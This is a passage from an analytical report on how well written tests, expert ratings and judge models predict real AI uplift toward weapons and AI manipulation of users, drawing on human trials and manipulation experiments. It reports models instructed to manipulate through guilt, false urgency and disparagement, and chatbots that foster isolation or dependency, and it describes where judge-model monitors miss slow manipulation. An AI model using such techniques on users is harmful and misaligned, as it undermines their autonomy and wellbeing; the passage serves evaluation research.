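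The revisionist comparison probably overstates uplift. Group B didn't return for a second day with only the internet, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of four more hours of work.

### Expert-level plans without material uplift

The researchers also measured how good the model's help looked, without comparing it with anything else. These measures gave very different pictures of the four domains:

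| Domain | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level | Model-assisted plans with "instructional" conversations | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | no |
| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | no |

Experts rated almost the same share of chemical and radiological plans as expert-level, but the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. A developer who saw only the ratings could not have known that the two domains differed in uplift.

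The ratings have no baseline. Gupta and colleagues calculated the expert-level share only for plans written or revised with the model. If people with only the internet wrote chemical plans that were nearly as good, the model added little, however expert its instructions were. (The paper sometimes describes the rated items as plans and sometimes as conversations, but neither version includes a comparison group.)

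The "instructional" column comes from an automated keyword measure. It counts a conversation as instructional if one of the model's replies contains both a word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and a word from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram". This is broad enough to include harmless text such as most bread recipes. A plan passed if it had at least one such conversation, and there were about 19 conversations for every model-assisted plan, so nearly every plan passed in every domain. The model may have almost always given instructions of some kind, but the measure doesn't show where those instructions made a difference.

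In the chemical domain, the researchers found no technical uplift, but the model's help with revision improved the operational parts of plans by nearly enough to count as material. In the radiological domain, the gains were clearest in the technical parts of plans written from scratch. Amazon responded by training the model further and strengthening its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

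*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference between automated scores and uplift. It describes a Nemesys trial with nearly 800 participants that also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. The two papers may describe the same trial, although their participant numbers differ. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent on an automated test of virology troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent. In the human trial, the model was still below the risk threshold in biology.

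### Estimates about plans that nobody will carry out

Gupta and colleagues call their experts' feasibility ratings "projective" because the experts were predicting what would happen if someone carried out a plan, and nobody can ethically test those predictions. The researchers regard this limit as unavoidable in research on weapons uplift, though better proxy tasks could reduce it.

The two groups of experts gave quite different estimates of the chance that a whole plan would succeed. For biological plans involving the model, the technical specialists' average estimate was 7 per cent and the operational specialists' was 25 per cent. Under a stricter definition of success, the averages were 2.6 and 19.6 per cent.

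Gupta and colleagues used the lower average in each case. Their threshold for the stricter definition was 4 per cent. The model stayed below it by the technical specialists' estimate but would have been far above it by the other estimate. The threshold was an approximation based on only four historical cases. Using the lower estimate makes sense if a plan needs both kinds of competence to succeed, but it makes a finding of danger less likely.

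The grading instructions required experts to make other guesses. They had to rate each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had worked. This makes the stages easier to compare, but a good score for a late stage is little evidence that anyone would get that far. Experts could also give credit for missing details if they were fairly sure that the participant could have supplied them with more time. When the plan came from a conversation with a model, the expert had to guess how much of it the participant understood.

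A judge model that matched these experts perfectly would only reproduce their guesses.

### Large gains in written answers

Some written trials avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. "In silico" means done entirely on computers. Participants who could use leading models from mid-2025 answered about 17 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet.

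The paper reports that the first group was 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The first group's accuracy was about 3.4 times as high, which is still a large gain.

The models often scored much higher alone than novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for novices with access to models and 33 per cent for experts with only the internet. An evaluator could therefore grade the models' own answers perfectly and still greatly overestimate how well novices would do with the models' help.

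On a set of very hard general questions, however, assisted novices scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21. A few participants found some of those questions posted online, so the comparison is less reliable. But a person who spends hours questioning several models may get more from them than a single answer would suggest.

Model access didn't help on every task. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method, an unusually good alternative to a model, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having one.

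Using a model also changed how people wrote. Their responses were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists, but they were slightly less clear. If a judge model scores long, orderly answers higher, this change in style could look like an increase in ability. The style could also undermine blind grading. In the Amazon trial, staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model, but an experienced grader might still have recognised the style.

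The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for written laboratory protocols. Non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who used only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute usually has a judge model score such protocols, and it checked a selection of AI-generated ones in a laboratory. Laboratory checks come closer to ground truth than expert opinion does, but when trained staff carry out a protocol, the result doesn't show whether the beginner who asked for it could do the same.

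News coverage made the gain sound larger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described a feasible protocol as "almost five times more likely" with a model, which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written feasible protocols, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the model group at 54 per cent, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

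### Better protocols that would still fail

Anthropic has run several written trials. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes giving participants up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts graded against a detailed rubric. People who used Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift ratios as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

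A later trial shows how much a plan's score can improve while the plan still doesn't work. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete laboratory protocol in 16 hours. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

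That is a reduction of about a third, and the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group with only the internet. But the best protocol still had two critical failures, so by the rubric none of the protocols would have worked. The improvement might matter for someone with enough expertise to find and fix the remaining mistakes, since there would be fewer of them, but a beginner who couldn't find them would be no closer to success.

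The same model looked more alarming in Anthropic's automated tests. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had chosen as a sign of notable capability. The corresponding threshold in the protocol trial was an average below 1.8 critical failures, and the model's users averaged well above that. The two thresholds measure different things and may not be equally strict, but a developer who relied only on the automated scores would have missed the flaws in the protocols.

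In a separate trial with ten biologists, expert graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which could produce a longer, more detailed and well-organised version of a bad plan.

These trials depend on very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evaluation of a later model, agrees with the company's overall conclusion but objects that it relies heavily on subjective grading by a few experts. Only three experts assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

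### Results from the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which normally block some requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for a more dangerous workflow. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

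The researchers measured physical results, such as whether cells were alive, without knowing which group had produced each sample. They had registered their main outcome in advance: completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
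| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core sequence was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the completion rate and both groups to do much better than they did.

Other results slightly favoured the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. This group succeeded at cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) about six days sooner. It was also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

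After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest increase in the success rate is most likely, but the interval also includes a modest decrease and an increase to more than double.

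Two smaller laboratory trials add little to the estimate. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempt a common procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the model about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the results don't show what people could have done alone. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and found no evidence of uplift.

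Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (lab work with liquids and living material). This is evidence against the view that a lack of practical skill always stops beginners, but without a success rate for similar novices who had no model, it doesn't measure uplift.

### Why good text may not help a beginner

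Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had trouble using the models' answers. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Novices had little reason to doubt a confident answer, even when it contained errors that an expert might have noticed.

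Some of the advice may also have been hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that one would have.

An answer can be impossible to check from its text alone. In early tests for the Los Alamos trial, a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video told participants to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button. An evaluator reading that instruction would have no reason to mark it down unless it knew which machine the participants were using. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but some participants complained that its answers were so detailed that they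 slowed the work.

The evidence on practical skill is mixed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the internet-only group completed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Everyone in Anthropic's small trial also did surprisingly well. An evaluator that lowered every score to allow for tacit knowledge would therefore score some tasks too low.

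People with more training may benefit more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the effect may depend on what users already know. Experts from a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge and still recognise bad advice. Mythos Preview similarly seemed most useful to Anthropic's expert testers on the subjects they knew least about, though one tester warned that this might be partly because they couldn't spot its errors there. The same text can therefore help a trained biologist much more than a novice.

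### Could the laboratory trials have detected uplift?

The two main explanations for the weak laboratory results are that scores for text may overstate how much a model helps people do the work, and that the trials may have been too small and too early to detect the help.

Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to answer its main question. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. So few people finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. Even if the odds tripled, a trial of this size would miss the effect about one time in four.

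A task reveals little about the model if nearly everyone fails it or nearly everyone completes it. In Anthropic's small trial, nearly everyone completed the task. The opposite problem also occurs outside biology. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, participants attempted three complete simulated attacks on computer systems. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, and most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant.

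Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people could complete without a model. Hong and colleagues' core sequence met that requirement, but very few people completed it with a model either. Ideally, people would usually fail the task without the model and usually complete it with the model, but researchers can't be sure a task meets this standard until they run the trial.

Both papers favour breaking a task into stages and recording how far each person gets. This makes small benefits easier to see, as it did for the 22 intermediate steps. But progress through more stages, like a protocol with fewer critical failures, might mean either that a person would succeed with another month or that they would get stuck slightly later.

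Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that such trials should abandon formal significance tests, because people vary too much and the samples are too small. They prefer detailed observation of how a model helps or misleads someone. They found the missing red button this way, which a success rate would not have explained. Their approach is less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, since that requires an estimate of the effect's size.

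### What results from mid-2025 models mean now

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used models from the same period, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the written tests, accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. In the laboratory, the estimated gain per task was a factor of about 1.4, and the upper end of its interval was 2.62. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed and the laboratory estimate came from an unplanned analysis. It still suggests that, for beginners using mid-2025 models, gains on paper overstated gains in practice. It doesn't support the claim that those models gave no practical help.

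The results are a much weaker guide to newer models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study could use GPT-5 only in roughly the last dozen of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available 11 days after GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, partly because later systems may have better tools and users may become more skilled at working with them.

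Results from written trials have already gone out of date. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a RAND trial with 2023 models and an OpenAI trial with GPT-4. Neither found a statistically significant improvement in biological planning or knowledge tasks. By 2025, trials by Anthropic and by Zhang and colleagues found large gains in written work. Laboratory results could also change, perhaps with a delay.

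Anthropic's own judgements have become less reassuring. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats the models as able to help with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that they had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic also said that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for current models was no longer certain.

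Those judgements draw largely on written plans, expert opinion and automated tests. They are good reasons to run new laboratory trials, but they can't show how much the laboratory results have changed, because better text may not lead to better practical results. Some improvement is still likely, because a newer model that recommends the right materials would remove one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed. It would help less with the obstacles that led both groups to prefer YouTube, unless it could also watch the beginner work and point out mistakes.

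## Experiments on manipulation and what a transcript leaves out

Researchers running a trial of manipulation must decide which changes in a person's mind count and then measure them, whereas a laboratory trial can end with a check of whether the cells are alive. In one large trial, a model that used manipulative techniques more than three times as often was not detectably better at changing people's minds about public policy. Judge models can recognise blatant techniques in a single message, but there is little evidence that they can recognise influence that builds up over weeks.

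### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is an objectionable kind of persuasion, and philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable. Three common accounts give different verdicts on the chatbot that remarks, truthfully, on forty evenings that a user's sister has not called:

| Account | Influence is manipulative if it... | Verdict on the forty remarks |
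|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | works without engaging the person's judgement | Manipulative if repetition does the work that evidence should do |
| Trickery | leads the person into a mistake, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion | Manipulative if the sister does care and the user comes to think she doesn't |
| Pressure | makes it unpleasant to refuse, without using force | Probably not manipulative, because the chatbot asks for nothing |

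Each account of manipulation fits some cases poorly. A guilt trip gives its target a reason to act, so it doesn't clearly bypass reasoning. Nagging doesn't have to involve trickery, and flattery involves no pressure. A rubric has to specify which account to use, or graders will each apply their own and may disagree even when they read the conversation the same way.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), combines the first two accounts. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person is free to examine and reject. The study's list of eight techniques also includes social pressure and false urgency, which fit the third account better.

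The word "deliberately" is hard for a judge model to apply because the judge has to guess from an ordinary transcript whether the target model had a goal at all. In an experiment, the researchers know the goal because they wrote it into the prompt.

### Technique, effect and harm

An evaluation of manipulation can measure whether a chatbot used a manipulative technique, whether the technique changed the person's beliefs or behaviour, and whether the change harmed them. These do not always occur together. A chatbot that invents a deadline to get someone to book a dental check-up uses a manipulative technique and may well change their behaviour, but probably does them good. The same lie has no effect on someone who rings the dentist and learns there is no deadline. A chatbot that sincerely recommends a bad savings account can cost someone money without manipulating them.

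A transcript shows only the manipulation technique. To measure its effect, researchers need a comparison group and the person's views before and after the conversation. To measure harm, they also need to know what was good for that person, which may not be clear for months.

Ethical rules prevent researchers from causing serious harm, so experiments measure small substitutes, such as whether participants give up part of a bonus of a few pounds. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment cannot test whether an evaluator predicts harm that serious.

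Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. If so, a model's use of manipulative techniques is worth measuring whether or not they work. But measuring how often a model used them doesn't show how often it changed anyone's mind.

### Why scoring one message at a time misses slow manipulation

Suppose a friendly chatbot mentions an absent relative on 1 evening in 10, and a chatbot whose replies tend to isolate its users makes the same remark, word for word, on 4 evenings in 10. An evaluator that reads one evening at a time can only flag the remark or let it pass. If it flags the remark, it catches the isolating chatbot on 40 per cent of evenings and wrongly flags the friendly one on 10 per cent.

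Over 60 evenings, the friendly chatbot would make about 6 mentions on average and the isolating one about 24. An evaluator that reads all 60 evenings together and flags any chatbot with 14 or more mentions would miss the isolating chatbot about 0.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flag the friendly one about as often, assuming the evenings are independent. All the useful evidence is in how often the mentions occur, which can't be measured from a single message.

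This evaluator did well because it had been told what to count. A judge model that reads a real conversation has to detect the pattern without being told what to look for, and some patterns consist of things the chatbot never says, such as "why not ring her?"

Even a complete transcript of one session can leave out relevant history, because many chatbots keep notes about a user between sessions. If a chatbot noted on the third evening that the user is afraid of being abandoned, a judge that reads only the fortieth evening can't distinguish small talk about the user's sister from a remark that draws on that fear.

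A transcript may also leave out who the user is. "You can always talk to me instead" might comfort a traveller stuck at an airport but discourage a lonely widower from phoning his son.

### Do manipulative techniques change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They then learned more in one of three ways:

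- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques
- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation
- a set of information cards, with no AI

The conversations had at least five exchanges. All three groups received one-sided information, so the comparison is between a persuasive chatbot and persuasive cards. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

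The following table shows the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the view that the model or the cards promoted.

| | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The model was much more persuasive than the cards on investments and somewhat more persuasive on policy. On supplements, it beat the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. Participants found it repetitive and less helpful on supplements, perhaps because of its safety training on health. The cards were also unusually effective there.

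People's actions changed less than their beliefs. About 60 to 62 per cent of the people who discussed investments with the model staked part of a bonus on their choice, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. The groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to pay for a supplement or donate to a campaign.

A judge model then checked every response in the policy conversations for the eight techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model being judged had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when that model had only a goal. Yet 49 per cent of people switched sides with the instructions and 46 per cent with only the goal, a difference that could be due to chance.

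This is good evidence that the frequency of these techniques is a poor guide to their effect on policy views, but it doesn't show that manipulation never works. Across the three subjects and four measures of belief and behaviour, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, one on investments and two on supplements. The researchers hadn't validated the judge model on those two subjects and didn't use it there, so nobody knows whether more frequent use of the techniques explains the differences.

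In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show that fear and guilt backfire, since the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. Still, an evaluator that adds up techniques would count an appeal to fear as a sign of greater influence, even though such appeals went with less persuasion in these conversations.

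Results from one country also carried over poorly to another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, 22 showed a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. The materials differed slightly between countries, so culture may not explain all of the difference. Whatever its cause, a score based only on the text would not reflect it.

### Influence through ordinary information

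A model can also be very persuasive without using anything on a list of manipulative techniques. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three concerned British political issues, and the researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information. They compared the change in people's agreement, on a 100-point scale, with the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

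The AI models moved people by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. AI models made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a debater's messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A turn-by-turn rubric for manipulation gives no grounds for flagging a relevant fact, so every message in the most persuasive conversations could pass. The limit changed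 speed as well as length, and many transcripts don't record reply times.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, whereas accuracy would matter a great deal if the persuasion worked by trickery. People who had received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An evaluator therefore needs to check facts and can't rely on users to report being misled.

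Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion but didn't assess whether any of it was manipulative. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, so their implications for long-horizon manipulation are unclear. Ten conversations would leave a lasting change of 19 points if the 1.9 points left by each added up, but only about 2 points if each conversation renewed the same effect. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

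Their data could also help test whether judge models can predict how much a conversation will change someone's mind. But the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, lets the researchers share only 24 example transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal details, and somebody could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. Publishing good reference labels for manipulation is therefore hazardous, much like publishing a good rubric for weapons assistance.

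### What repeated conversations do over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions used humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

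In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew more attached, becoming sadder each week about ending their conversations. The increase was slightly larger with the warmer chatbots, although much of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

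Some effects appeared only after repeated use. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer chatbots scored 5.8 points higher on interest in future AI companionship and 4.9 points higher on belief that AI is conscious. After a single conversation, neither difference was distinguishable from zero, so an evaluation based on one session would have missed both. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the chatbot but not to the single-conversation or four-week group, so differences between the participants in those groups may explain part of the contrast.

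The results are another reason not to treat technique as a measure of effect. In a separate check, people saw the versions as steadily more relationship-seeking as the researchers increased the setting. But attachment peaked at the second-warmest version, probably because the warmest one put people off. A judge model that ranked the five versions perfectly by their behaviour would have wrongly put the warmest one first for attachment.

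Relationship-seeking by the chatbot made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health after four weeks, though that average could hide harm to a few. About 23 per cent of participants came to like their chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one.

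The researchers gave some of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but the added memory made little difference to most outcomes. Leaving the chatbot's memory out of a transcript may therefore be a small problem for typical use. It could still be a serious one if a model used what it remembered to target someone's weaknesses, which these chatbots had no instructions to do.

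In a second four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people whose daily prompts were personal became slightly less emotionally dependent on it than people who chose their own topics. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people assigned emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people assigned political ones. The different comparison groups may explain the disagreement, because people who choose their own topics may choose personal ones.

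People who used the chatbot more in the second trial ended up lonelier and more dependent. Nobody had assigned them to use it more, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Smaller studies also disagree. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people's attraction to a chatbot fell over seven short conversations, and a five-week study in which active users became more attached but not more dependent. Results vary so much that nobody can yet write a rubric that uses features of a long conversation to make reliable predictions about the user.

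### How well judge models read long conversations

Most available checks cover single responses. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge model on responses that, according to academic experts on manipulation and influence, clearly did or didn't contain a given technique. It was 94.8 per cent accurate. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. On this set, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, and people confirmed only 70 per cent of the judge's flags.

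Those two figures also imply that the judge missed at least about 24 per cent of the responses in which people found the technique. Out of 100 responses in the harder set, about 57 of its verdicts were correct and 43 were wrong. If all 57 correct verdicts were flags, about 25 of the wrong verdicts would also be flags and the other 18 would be misses. The judge would then have missed 18 of the 75 responses that people said contained the technique. If some of the correct verdicts were not flags, it would have missed a larger share.

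The lay labellers may have mislabelled some of the harder set. When experts reviewed a small sample, they agreed more with the judge model than with the lay labellers. But their agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with the lay labellers was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues read this as a sign that the judge is more stable than laypeople, but it is at least as much a sign that nobody's labels for borderline cases are reliable enough to serve as ground truth.

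False alarms become a bigger problem as conversations get longer, even if the judge is equally accurate on every message. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, and the evaluator flags any conversation that contains a flagged response:

| Responses in a harmless conversation | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

These figures hold if the errors are independent. A developer could require several flags before acting, but would then miss conversations with only one seriously manipulative message.

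Giving the judge the whole conversation avoids this arithmetic but makes the task harder. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same documents and planted a flaw in one turn of one conversation. In some pairs, the flawed turn contradicted an earlier answer or broke an instruction from the start of the conversation. To earn credit, a judge model had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw from a list of seven. With six-turn conversations, a random guess would earn credit 1 time in 84.

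The 21 judge models' scores spanned nearly 1,200 points on an Elo scale like the one used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a gap that size would separate a judge with a 1 per cent chance of getting a pair completely right from one with a chance of about 91 per cent. Weaker judges tended to blame the same type of flaw repeatedly. Rewriting the instructions for a middling judge didn't make it as good as the best judges at its price. The choice of judge model therefore matters a great deal for conversations, and careful instructions may not make up for a weak one.

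*RankJudge* gives encouraging results for the best judges, but it tests something easier than recognising slow manipulation. Each flawed conversation goes wrong at a particular turn, and a source document shows what the answer should have been. The forty remarks about the sister contain no flawed turn. Tang and colleagues also removed the hardest pairs because many had doubtful labels, which may have excluded some difficult but valid cases.

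In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used judge models to score chatbots in emotionally and ethically charged conversations. They describe their human check on those judges as small-scale. The chatbots failed more often as the conversations became more heated, for example by sympathising so much that they stopped challenging a user's excuses. But the simulated users followed a schedule that made them more hostile in each successive fifth of the conversation, so the scores can't show whether length alone makes chatbots worse. The scores also can't rule out that the judge models became harsher or less accurate towards the end.

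To find out how length affects a judge, researchers would have to plant the same pattern in conversations of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 turns, and measure how often the judge detects it and how often it reports one that isn't there. Jin and colleagues' judge model badly overrated the safety of unsafe conversations of only five rounds, which gives some reason to expect trouble with longer ones.

### Simulated users

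To study long-horizon manipulation, a language model can play the part of a user and hold a simulated year of conversations with a chatbot in an afternoon. The same trial with real people would take a year and might harm them. The simulation is useful only if simulated users elicit the same behaviour from the target model as people do. To measure the effects of manipulation, simulated users' stated views must also change in the way people's views do.

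The evidence on the first point is not good. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, who varied in how much they knew and how readily they accepted the model's advice:

| Share of responses with a manipulative technique | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The rates were more than twice as high with simulated people as with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two groups behave. Those differences may explain the gap, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers could also prompt the target model to act more adversarially when no real person was involved. The two conditions ranked in the same order with both groups, and the three most common techniques were the same. Simulated users might therefore be good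 enough for comparing versions of a model, even if they give the wrong rate.

Designers also have to work to make simulated users believable. In Deng and colleagues' early tests, some became hostile immediately and others showed no change in emotion, so the researchers added the schedule. They say they didn't intend the simulator to reproduce real users fully. They also gave each simulated user a fixed set of values and attitudes to keep throughout the conversation. This makes sense for testing whether a chatbot gives in to pressure, but it can't show whether a chatbot changes people, because the simulated users are designed not to change.

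Simulated users who can change their minds may not do so as real people would. If one says after forty evenings that it no longer trusts its sister, the language model has predicted what such a character would write. To check that prediction, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with those of people in a trial, such as Kirk and colleagues' participants, over the same period. Without that comparison, a judge model's score for a simulated conversation combines the judge's errors with the simulator's.

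### Is technique still worth scoring?

A developer could accept all this and still want to count manipulative techniques to find suspicious conversations for a person to read. A screen like this doesn't have to predict how much each user will change, and it can run before release, when there are no real users to measure.

The evidence supports a limited version of this. The judge model in the Google DeepMind study was accurate on clear examples, and it easily distinguished a model instructed to manipulate from one given only a goal. False alarms can't explain that difference, because the judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of responses in simulated conversations where the target model simply tried to help someone decide. A developer could learn a good deal from such a tool about whether a new model had started to use guilt or false urgency without instructions.

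Its value as a screen for subtler manipulation is much less certain. It missed at least roughly a quarter of the techniques that lay labellers found in the harder set. That set also came from responses an earlier judge had flagged, so it couldn't reveal cases that both versions missed. Classifiers that developers run on real conversations can have the same blind spots.

Screening messages one at a time does little to detect influence that builds up slowly. Developers could also track patterns across all of a user's sessions, such as how often a chatbot discourages contact with other people. These counts would be inexpensive, but researchers would still have to test them against what happened to the users.

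## Automated classifiers applied to real conversations

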